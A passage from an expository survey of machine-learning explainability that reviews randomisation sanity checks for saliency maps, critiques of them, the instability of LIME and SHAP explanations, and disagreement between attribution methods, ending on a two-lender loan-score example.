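Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in two ways. In the cascading version, they re-initialised the output layer, then each layer below it in turn, until no learned weights were left. In the independent version, they re-initialised one layer at a time and kept the others as trained, to see which layers a map depends on.

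The label test compares a method's maps for two networks with the same architecture, one trained on the true labels and the other on a copy of the data with the labels shuffled. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so the second network can only memorise them. Adebayo and colleagues trained it to over 95% accuracy on the training set, but it did no better than guessing on new images. A method that produces the same maps for both networks can't be explaining how images relate to labels. In their example, an explanation of a CT scan that stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random can't be explaining how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

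For the ImageNet photographs they used a trained Inception v3 network, which they re-initialised in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron (a network without convolutions, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer). They trained these two on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and ran the label test only on them. To compare two maps they used four measures:

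- the rank correlation of the pixels' scores, signs included;
- the same rank correlation after dropping the signs;
- SSIM (the structural similarity index), which compares the two maps patch by patch, using means, variances and covariance;
- the correlation between the maps' histograms of gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of the edges in each region.

Identical maps score 1 on all four measures. A calibration test compared real gradient maps for 50 images with masks of random noise, and every score was very close to 0.

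The result depends heavily on whether the scores keep their signs. Suppose four pixels score 4, 3, 2 and 1 before randomisation, and −4, 3, −2 and 1 afterwards. The rank correlation is 1 if we ignore the signs, because the order hasn't changed, but −0.4 if we keep them, because the top pixel has dropped to the bottom.

### Which methods passed

The plain gradient map passed both tests. It changed when the weights changed, and both it and SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially for the network that had memorised shuffled labels.

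Adebayo and colleagues also judged that Grad-CAM passed. Its maps changed under the parameter test and became more disconnected under the label test. The result is less clear than the paper's summary suggests, because on Inception v3 Grad-CAM's SSIM scores stayed among the highest, alongside those of the methods that failed. Coarse, smooth maps may score as similar on SSIM whatever the network has learned.

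Guided Backpropagation failed, as its maps did not change on any network or dataset, however far the cascade had gone. Re-initialising any single layer also made little difference. The most worrying example was another network, an Inception v4 that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The Guided Backpropagation map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map from a network with random weights. A radiologist who used the map to check an estimate would have seen virtually the same picture if the network had learned nothing. In the label test, Guided Backpropagation's maps did change visibly, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit when the network had memorised random labels.

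Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map, also failed, but this result is in some doubt. A reviewer of the manuscript by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps beside them. In one picture, the Guided Grad-CAM map was nonzero where the Grad-CAM map was zero, which is impossible if it is the product of the two maps. If the published results have the same fault, the paper in effect reports Guided Backpropagation's failure twice.

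Integrated Gradients and gradient times input fell in between. After several blocks had been randomised, the bird was still recognisable in both maps, and the rank correlation without signs, SSIM and HOG all stayed high. But the rank correlation with signs fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, as it did for the plain gradient. So these maps still showed where the bird was, but no longer showed which pixels counted for the prediction and which against it.

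### Where the familiar shapes come from

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both multiply a term that depends on the model by one that depends only on the image. In MNIST the background pixels have the value 0, so their product is 0 whatever the gradient is, and the digit stands out even if the gradient is pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by multiplying a fixed input by random vectors instead of gradients. The structure of the input dominated the result, especially for images with many zeros. One reviewer thought the real problem was instead that these methods treat zero as special, which makes some sense when zero means "no pen stroke" but not in a photograph, where it only means black.

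In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured how much the multiplier (x − b), the difference between the input and the baseline, contributes. They ran the cascade on an Inception network with and without this factor. Without it, the maps looked random from the third re-initialised layer on, and SSIM was about half as high as with it.

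They then tried text, using BERT, a language model they had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. After randomisation, the maps from both versions of Integrated Gradients had a median similarity to the originals close to zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and users add up the scores for those numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in the sum, so the multiplier leaves no visible outline. The result for Integrated Gradients therefore depends on the kind of data, although Kokhlikyan and colleagues averaged over only ten examples. They advise users to compare their explanations with and without the multiplier.

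Outlines can also appear without any multiplier. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3-by-3 filter w, a ReLU after it, and an output that adds up the results over the whole image. The gradient at a pixel is

```
∂f/∂x(i,j) = Σ  w(k,l) × [ 1 if the unit at (i+k, j+l) is active, otherwise 0 ]
```

where the sum runs over the nine units around the pixel. In a uniform region the nine units are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same everywhere: the sum of all nine weights, or zero. Near an edge some units are active and others aren't, and the gradient takes other values. The edge shows up in the map for almost any filter, including a random one. A reviewer replied that a one-layer convolutional network really is a kind of edge detector, so a map full of edges may describe it correctly. That seems right for this toy network. It doesn't help with Inception v3,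 where the trained network recognises birds and the random one doesn't.

The fullest account of why Guided Backpropagation fails came out before the sanity checks did. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, consider a network with random weights: one convolutional layer with many filters, a ReLU, and an output layer. They prove that with enough filters

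```
Guided Backpropagation map ≈ x   (the input image itself)
gradient map               ≈ random noise
```

Guided Backpropagation redraws the input image because of how it combines filters at each small patch. A filter's unit is active only if the filter resembles the patch at least a little, meaning that their product is positive. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the active units with a positive output weight, so the map at that patch is a positively weighted sum of filters that all resemble it. The differences between the filters average out, and what they have in common, the patch, remains. This happens at every patch, whichever class the map is supposed to explain. The gradient map sums the filters of all active units, about half of them with negative weights, so the resemblance cancels as well.

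For 3-by-3 colour patches, about a thousand filters, a realistic number, are enough for a close match. The patches have to be small, though. A network without convolutions, where each unit takes the whole image as input, couldn't match the picture quality of 64 convolutional filters even with 70,000 units.

Nie and colleagues found that in a trained VGG-16 the filters block some patches, mainly those without edges, so Guided Backpropagation redraws only part of the picture. The convolutional layers determine which part. Randomising the layers above them made almost no difference, while randomising the first convolutional layer blurred the map. The maps were also nearly the same for every class. When Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, the gradient map changed a great deal but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly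 changed.

This finding differs slightly from what Adebayo and colleagues call "independent of the model". In VGG-16 the maps do depend on learned weights, but those weights filter the image in the same way for all classes. The maps are therefore not much more useful than model-independent ones for explaining why the network chose "busby" over "panda".

Criticism of Guided Backpropagation was available before the survey by Guidotti and colleagues listed the method. Nie and colleagues released their paper in May 2018, and the journal version of the survey, which added Guided Backpropagation, came out that August. Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests in December. Neither of the two critical papers tested LIME or SHAP.

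### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, agree that nobody should use an explanation that ignores the model, but they doubt that Adebayo and colleagues had shown that any method does this. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and a random network may well respond to the digit too. The two maps then match even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the model. ImageNet has a milder form of the problem, since its photographs mostly show one centred object. In causal terms, the task confounds the comparison because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the experimenter tests it on.

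So they built tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random one wouldn't:

- They deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- They put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, say an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from the first of two groups of classes. It reached about 77%.

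In all three cases the Guided Backpropagation maps differed from those of a random network, and in the last two they highlighted the correct object. The trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for a random network and a network trained only on ordinary ImageNet also highlighted the baboon.

These experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model. But the evidence consists mainly of example maps, and it is compatible with what Nie and colleagues found. A network that isn't trained to label baboons could learn to filter them out in its convolutional layers, and the map would then leave them out for every class. The experiments don't show that the map would distinguish the evidence for "espresso" from the evidence for "acorn". The original result also still holds for ordinary photographs, which are what most users have. Yona and Greenfeld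 themselves conclude, more pessimistically, that both methods pass when the test is done carefully, and that the test may be too weak to tell methods apart.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to a different use of the test, which is to rank methods by how much their maps change. Their arguments can be checked independently, but they had a stake in the matter because five of them had helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which does poorly in such rankings. On the other side, Been Kim, a co-author of the sanity checks, had helped invent SmoothGrad.

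One argument is about noise. SSIM multiplies two factors, and one of them is

```
(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)
```

for patches of the two maps A and B, with a small constant C. If A and B are unrelated noise, their covariance is about zero, and so is the score. Since a low score counts as sensitivity to the model, a method that returned random numbers would come out at the top. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues had already shown that noise scores about 0, but they used it only to establish that high scores mean something. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, so part of the gradient's good result may come from its speckle.

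Another argument is that randomising only the top layers in the cascade leaves the lower part of the network intact. If the lower part doesn't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper part can make the output depend on the lake, and a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower part also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues proved that if one of two equally large groups of units is at least five times as active as the other, random weights have at most about a 6% chance of giving the weaker group the larger positive total. ResNet-34 also has skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. Re-initialising a single layer of this network left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so an explanation that changed completely would have been wrong.

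This can explain why a map stays partly the same halfway through the cascade, but not why it would stay the same at the end, when the lower layers are random too. Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed the same even then.

Binder and colleagues also compared the parameter test with an occlusion test. They replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred copies and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, nearly reversing the ranking from the parameter test. It is hard to say which test is more reliable. Blurring removes edges and texture, so a map that marks the regions richest in edges might do well whatever class the network has chosen. Binder and colleagues concede that occlusion produces implausible images, just as randomisation produces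 implausible models. They recommend using the parameter test only as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map at all.

They also point to the signs of the attributions. In a 2018 reply to an earlier paper by Adebayo and three co-authors, Sundararajan and Taly had argued that Integrated Gradients passes the cascading test if one keeps the signs. This is the fairer comparison for a method whose signs separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

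### Revised versions of the parameter test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test. Two of them had worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues. Their Smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that a method's score benefits less from noise in its maps. Gradient-based methods did worse on this version, while Guided Backpropagation's scores barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore explains some of the original difference between methods, but apparently not most of it.

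Their Efficient version drops the comparison of two maps altogether. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and calculates the entropy, a measure of how evenly the scores spread over the bins. The result is the relative increase when all the weights become random:

```
( entropy after − entropy before ) / entropy before
```

If the scores fall equally into two bins before the network is randomized and equally into four afterwards, the entropy rises from 0.69 to 1.39 and the result is about 1. The idea is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so a faithful map of it should be disorderly. In this version of the test, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the 2018 result, but no method was consistently the best.

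Hedström and colleagues also checked whether the tests' results hold up under small disturbances and react to large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three versions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. One of the new versions scored higher than the original in all 16 settings, but often by less than the margin of error. Random attributions, which ought to come last, sometimes ranked above real methods even in the Efficient version. These results are reasons not to put much weight on any ranking of saliency methods, including the one that rehabilitates Guided Backpropagation.

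Every method's maps changed at least slightly when the weights did, so every method passed the yes-or-no check. A check that counts any change as a pass will reject almost no methods. Rejecting a method such as Guided Backpropagation requires deciding how much change is enough, which again raises the problem of choosing a measure.

### What a pass and a fail establish

The parameter test has become routine. The systematic review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists it among the measures of fidelity, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to networks that locate objects. Several recent papers run it on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information across them, and most of these papers test a method they introduce. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer*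 (2025) includes pictures of maps that degrade as the layers are randomized one after another. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also reports numbers. Its rank correlation fell more steeply than its ordinary correlation when the final layer was randomized.

Whether a saliency map passes a randomisation test can depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer for medical images, the model's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with its original after full randomisation, which suggests a clear failure. Yet the rank correlation between patches had turned negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, about the level expected by chance. The measures also disagreed for an LRP variant in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026). After random weights replaced the last three layers of VGG-16, the maps scored about 1.00 on rank correlation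 and 0.99 on HOG, but only about 0.5 on SSIM.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) examines the calculation behind a map separately from the map itself. It describes each method by the routes along which scores travel back through the network, and measures how far those routes shift in the cascade. The routes shifted when the first layer was randomised and soon differed about as much as in a fully random network, yet some maps kept their structure. On a vision transformer, the sizes of the scores in one version of LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals after every layer was randomised. A method that fails the test may therefore still use the weights in its calculation, but the change doesn't show in the map, which is the only part a user sees.

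Failing this test is strong evidence against a particular use of a method. If the method gives nearly the same map for a trained network and a fully random one, on the kind of images a user cares about and on several measures with signs included, the map can't help the user find out what the trained network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld's results are a reason not to assume the method fails on every task, but they don't justify trusting it on a task where it has failed.

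Passing the two tests establishes much less than failing them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting attributions, calls them necessary but not sufficient. In an extreme case, a method could add up all of a network's weights, use the total to start a random number generator, and paint the output over the image. Its maps would change completely with any change in the weights, but they would explain nothing. A reviewer of the 2018 paper had already said that the tests can identify only bad explanations, not really good ones.

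Passing the randomisation test means more when there is other evidence for the explanation. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes a vision transformer whose explanation consists of contributions from parts of the image and pairs of parts. After re-initialisation, the rank correlation fell from 1 to 0, and accuracy on a set of bird photographs fell from 92% to 1.5%. The contributions also add up to the model's class score, to within rounding error, on all 5,794 test images. This checks the explanation directly against what the model computes, which the randomisation test can't do.

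*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 networks and five explanation methods, including gradient maps, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. Pretraining on a large dataset made the explanations depend more on the learned weights, but it didn't consistently move them closer to the regions that experts had marked. When detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, the networks separated sick from healthy patients fairly well, with an AUC of up to 0.87 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Yet the maps' highest-scoring pixels almost never fell inside the marked area, which covered only 1.4% of the image on average. The networks may have relied on something other than the collapsed lung, or the maps may not have shown what the networks used. A randomisation test can't distinguish between these two explanations.

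## Do the methods agree with each other, and with themselves?

In a randomisation test, researchers change the model and check that the explanation changes too. In the reverse test, they change something that doesn't affect the model's output and check that the explanation stays the same. Several groups ran reverse tests in 2017 and 2018, and most of the methods they tried failed at least one. The reasons a lender gives an applicant could therefore depend on how a programmer stored the data, or on a random draw that nobody recorded.

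### Changes that shouldn't matter

The same picture can have more than one numerical format. Programs usually store an MNIST digit with 0 for the background and 1 for the pen stroke, but −1 and 0 would work just as well. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on the first format and built a twin for the second. They kept all the weights and adjusted only the bias, a constant that each first-layer unit adds to its weighted sum:

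```
first network:   w·x + b
twin:            w·(x + m) + (b − w·m)  =  w·x + b
```

Here m is the shift, −1 for every pixel. The two networks have the same outputs and gradients for every digit, so any difference between their explanations comes from the storage format.

Gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation maps were identical for the two networks. Gradient times input maps differed because the method multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. A pen-stroke pixel has the value 1 in the first format, so its score is its gradient, but in the second format its value and score are both 0. Background pixels score 0 in the first format and minus their gradient in the second. Integrated Gradients results depended on the baseline. An all-zero baseline gave different maps, since zero means black in one format and white in the other, while a baseline set to each format's value for black gave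 matching ones. Whether SmoothGrad maps matched depended on whether the maps of the method it was averaging did.

Kindermans and colleagues then used a checkered pattern as the shift. The twin network cancelled it out as before, but the pattern appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps even with the black baseline.

This is less damaging to Integrated Gradients than it looks, because the scores don't change if the user shifts the baseline together with the data. The difference x − b stays the same, as do the gradients along the line. The checkered pattern caused trouble because a plain dark image no longer stood for "no digit". Still, a person looking at the map can't see which baseline produced it. Passing this test is also only weak evidence that a method is reliable, since Guided Backpropagation passed it but failed the parameter test.

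Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered the picture itself, but so slightly that people couldn't see the difference and the network gave the same label. They tested gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs. When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. When they instead searched for the most disruptive change, they could move the map's bright area to another part of the picture. In one example, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above it.

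The 30% figure probably overstates how much change a viewer would notice after random noise. If a high score moves to a neighbouring pixel, the original pixel counts as lost. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The targeted changes did alter the shape. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

Their explanation starts from how fast the gradient itself changes. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the class score, a small change δ in the image changes the gradient by about

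```
H × δ
```

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so changes that are individually invisible can add up. In a model made of a single weighted sum followed by a nonlinear function, these changes alter every pixel's score by the same proportion, so the ranking of pixels stays the same. In a deep network the proportions differ from pixel to pixel, so the ranking can change.

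Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this fragility to the network, not the explanation methods. A gradient map gives the slope at one point, and the slope really is different at the new point. That seems right, but it doesn't help a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy. If two scans look the same and get the same diagnosis, maps that highlight different areas are a poor guide, even if both are accurate.

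Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, extended this kind of test to LIME and SHAP. For an input x with a list of scores E(x), they searched the nearby inputs x′ for the largest value of

```
‖ E(x) − E(x′) ‖  /  ‖ x − x′ ‖
```

A high ratio means that a small change in the input changes the explanation a lot. No particular value counts as acceptable, so they used the ratio only to compare methods. On a linear classifier with two features, LIME and SHAP were both stable. On a small neural network, their scores varied considerably between neighbouring points, and the two methods often contradicted each other. On MNIST, slight noise barely changed the predicted probability but significantly changed the explanations from every method they tested, LIME's most of all. They also found an almost identical copy of a photograph of a bull mastiff that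 changed the network's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map.

LIME has another source of instability. As *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) points out, it draws a new set of altered copies every time it runs, so the same input can get different scores. The ratio above divides that difference by a tiny distance, which may exaggerate how sensitive LIME is to the input. Users can fix the random seed to get the same scores every time, but a different seed can still give different scores. Drawing more copies reduces the variation.

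Part of the instability depends on how steep the model is. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that scores from SmoothGrad and C-LIME can't change faster than the model's steepest slope divided by 2σ, where σ is the level of noise added to the input. C-LIME is a form of LIME that adds this noise instead of deleting parts of the input. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, derive a similar guarantee for SHAP, in which smoother models give more similar explanations for similar inputs.

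Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the purpose of an explanation determines whether it should be steadier than the model it explains. An engineer looking for bugs wants to see that the model reacts to background noise, while someone studying the disease or market behind the data needs the explanation to leave that noise out. The surveys rarely made this distinction, although all three of these papers were public before the journal version of the survey by Guidotti and colleagues and the first finished version of Molnar's book.

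People can also manipulate LIME and SHAP to make a discriminatory classifier look harmless, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*.

### The same applicant, explained twice

SHAP's scores can change even when the model and the input stay the same, because users often save computing time by drawing a small random sample of background data. For the two-feature loan formula, a sample of 100 applicants might include 45 with a steady income and 55 with a clean record. The applicant with both would then get 0.275 for income and 0.225 for the record, instead of 0.25 each, and the next sample could easily reverse the order.

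Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often this happens with real data. They used four datasets, two on credit, one on diabetes and one on income, and trained several kinds of model on each. For every test case they ran SHAP five times on the same trained model, each time with a new background sample of 100 rows, a common size in SHAP's official tutorials. In their opening example, a model rejects an applicant with high confidence. In one run the top three reasons are the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another they are savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. An applicant who wanted to do better next time would get completely different advice from the two lists.

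That example is extreme. With the same type of neural network, the most important feature kept first place in 96% to 97% of runs on the small German Credit dataset and on the diabetes data. But on Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 borrowers, the top feature differed between two runs 42.9% of the time. This dataset has only ten features, so the researchers could include all 1,024 sets of them, and the differences should come from the background sample alone.

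How stable SHAP looks also depends on the measure. Hwang and colleagues compared the top three features of each pair of runs against a reference level obtained by moderately shuffling a single ranking. Depending on the dataset, between 24% and 49% of pairs differed by more than that. When they instead measured the distance between the two lists of SHAP scores, almost no pairs exceeded the corresponding reference level. The scores hardly change between runs, but when several features have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reorder them. People who read explanations as a ranked list will therefore see more instability than people who read the scores. Explanations of confident predictions were also unstable, and on the Give Me Some Credit dataset they were sometimes less stable than those of uncertain predictions.

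The obvious remedy is a larger sample. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger background sets gave steadier scores and rankings, and recommended using the whole training set if possible. This can be slow. Even with 100 rows, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a graphics processor to explain 9,000 borrowers in one configuration on the Give Me Some Credit dataset.

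Another option, which needs less computation, is to summarise the training data with k-means clustering and use 100 typical cases as the background. The runs then barely differ, but they can all be far from the explanation that the full training data would give. For a decision tree on the same dataset, 89% of the k-means explanations differed from the full-data explanation by more than the reference level for the top three features, compared with 6% for random samples.

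Hwang and colleagues avoid calling this an error, since a different background defines a different quantity. A larger sample reduces random variation between samples, but someone still has to decide whom the sample should represent. A rejected borrower could be compared with all applicants, with those who got the loan, or with people of the same age.

### How often different methods conflict

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first asked 25 data scientists what they would call a disagreement between methods. The interviewees worked at three American technology and finance companies and used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Only one thought the scores were directly comparable. The interviewees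 looked at which features ranked highest, in what order, and with which sign.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method ranks a loan applicant's top three features as income (+), debt (−) and age (+), and another ranks them as income (+), age (−) and debt (−).

| Measure | What it compares | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of top features that both lists contain | 3/3 |
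| Rank agreement | share that also have the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | share of top features in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | the order of a chosen set of features | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs in the same order | 2/3 |

They then applied six methods (LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad) to four datasets. The datasets were COMPAS (4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each), German Credit (1,000 loan applicants, with 20 features), a collection of news sentences, and ImageNet. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. For methods that rely on random samples, they either increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized or used far more than recommended. So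 the random variation that Hwang and colleagues measured doesn't explain most of the conflicts between methods.

On COMPAS, the methods agreed fairly well about which five features were most important, but any two lists of five out of seven features share at least three. They agreed less about order and sign. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings were negatively correlated for at least some defendants. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has more features, and even more on text, where fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words usually had the same position in both methods' lists.

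For images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. The rankings from LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored whole patches, had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001, about what one would expect from two unrelated maps.

A second group of 25 people, about half of them from universities, saw pairs of explanations for a COMPAS prediction and said which one they would rely on. They judged that 68% of the pairs mostly or completely disagreed, but the researchers had picked the examples to show different levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how common disagreement is. About a third of the time, people preferred a method for its theory or because its paper was more recent. Another third of the time, they chose the explanation that matched their intuition. In 23% of cases,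 they said that LIME and SHAP were the right methods for tabular data. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient times input in 7.0%.

These reasons have little to do with whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Choosing by intuition may be the worst of them, because if a model relies on something it shouldn't, the faithful explanation will look strange, and a person who trusts the more familiar one will miss the problem. The preference for SHAP also suggests that codifying the method influenced people, since they relied on its reputation and theory when they couldn't check its output.

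The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of the answers about resolving disagreements in daily work described personal rules of thumb or no method. Of the 14 people who answered, seven had rules of thumb, such as choosing the method with the better documentation, five didn't know what to do, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The sample is too small for a precise percentage, but nothing in the answers suggests that practitioners had a shared procedure.

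Newer work in public health has found a similar gap between methods. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, trained models to predict the severity of malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar. They added slight noise to each record and measured how much the explanations changed, on a scale where 1 means not at all:

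| Model | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.902 | 0.700 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.978 | 0.658 |
| Neural network | 0.694 | 0.738 |

All three models predicted almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99, so accurate predictions didn't guarantee stable explanations. But the dataset had only 253 records. The highest number in the table is also misleading, because SHAP sometimes gave every feature a score of zero when XGBoost was nearly certain of its prediction, and explanations made up of zeros can't change much. Ralinirina and colleagues also calculated a fidelity score, but it doesn't show which method was right. Their formula gives a high value when removing the top features leaves the prediction unchanged, but they interpret a high value as meaning that the prediction changed.

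### Different methods, different questions

Defenders of these methods can reply that they were never supposed to agree. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give this reply a mathematical form. (Two of them had also worked on the disagreement study.) They show that eight methods all do the same kind of thing, which is to fit a linear model to the black box on altered versions of the input. The methods differ in how they alter the input, and in whether the linear model has to match the black box's slopes or its outputs. Six of the eight are:

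| Method | How the input changes | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | very slight noise | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | more noise | slopes |
| Gradient times input | all features shrink together, very slightly | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | all features shrink together, by anything up to 100% | slopes |
| LIME | random features become zero; copies close to the original count for more | outputs |
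| Kernel SHAP | random features become zero; Shapley weights | outputs |

They call the set of altered inputs a neighbourhood and prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. If the black box is linear, d is zero and one explanation can fit everywhere. Otherwise, no explanation is best for all neighbourhoods. The theorem isn't hard to prove, since the second neighbourhood only needs to contain an input where the explanation does badly. Users may not care about that input.

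Saturation, where a function's output has gone flat, is a simple example. The gradient there correctly describes the effect of small changes to the input, and Integrated Gradients correctly describes the whole change in output between the baseline and the input. The two scores conflict only if both are supposed to measure the same thing.

This accounts for much of the pattern in the disagreement study. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed with those in the other. The difference is like that between an item's price and the amount a customer spent on it. Someone may spend more on bread than on saffron even though saffron costs far more per gram, and the two facts are consistent.

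Even explanations that give a feature opposite signs can both be correct. One data scientist told Krishna and colleagues about two explanations of a rejected loan. Bankruptcy counted towards the rejection in one and against it in the other. Both could be correct if the applicant had never been bankrupt, because a bankruptcy would make rejection more likely and not having one made it less likely.

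Han and colleagues also offer a rule for choosing a method. If the black box is linear, the explanation should recover its weights. For features that vary continuously, such as temperature, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this, while the other methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For yes-or-no features, LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion (which removes one feature at a time) qualify. For other discrete features, such as number of children, none of the eight methods does. The rule is clear, but it favours people who want to know the weights. Someone who wants to know how much each feature contributed to a score may well want the weight multiplied by the value.

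Tests of the methods have the same problem. Han and colleagues took a neural network that predicts life expectancy, altered the features that each method rated least important, and checked how little the prediction changed. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients did best. When they added noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The ranking from a test like this therefore depends partly on which alteration researchers choose.

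Several conflicts remain even if one accepts all of this. When two runs of SHAP give the same borrower different top reasons, the method, model and intended comparison are the same, so the difference is just sampling error. Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT don't fit the framework, so a conflict involving one of them can't be explained by a difference in neighbourhoods. And the framework's version of Kernel SHAP replaces absent features with zero, so it doesn't help anyone choose background data.

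The conflict between LIME and SHAP is harder to classify. In the framework, they differ only in how much weight they give each altered copy. This is a real mathematical difference, but it doesn't correspond to any question a loan applicant or doctor is likely to ask. Han and colleagues say it is futile to look for the best explanation without first specifying a neighbourhood. Most users have no basis for specifying one, and the practitioners in the disagreement study chose between methods by reputation and intuition instead.

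Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more about them, and lets the developer set how much. This may be useful if it leads to simpler models. But agreement alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods can share a fault. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs, where both work by removing patches. If the model reacts oddly to pictures with missing patches, both will be misled in the same way.

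Günther and colleagues doubt that better algorithms would solve the problem. They argue that explanations conflict because an explanation of one prediction is too limited a tool for analysing an arbitrarily complex function.

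## What do attribution scores prove about a complex model?

Many of the conflicts between explanations have technical fixes. A lender could settle on SHAP, use every past applicant as background data and calculate the scores without sampling error. An applicant who received those scores would still know very little about how the model treats other inputs, even slightly altered versions of the same application. Comparing two models that produce the same explanation is the easiest way to see this.

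### Two lenders, one explanation

The first lender uses the earlier loan score, g = (x₁ + x₂)/2, in which x₁ stands for a steady income and x₂ for a clean repayment record. The second lender uses

```
f(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ = x₂, and 0 otherwise
```

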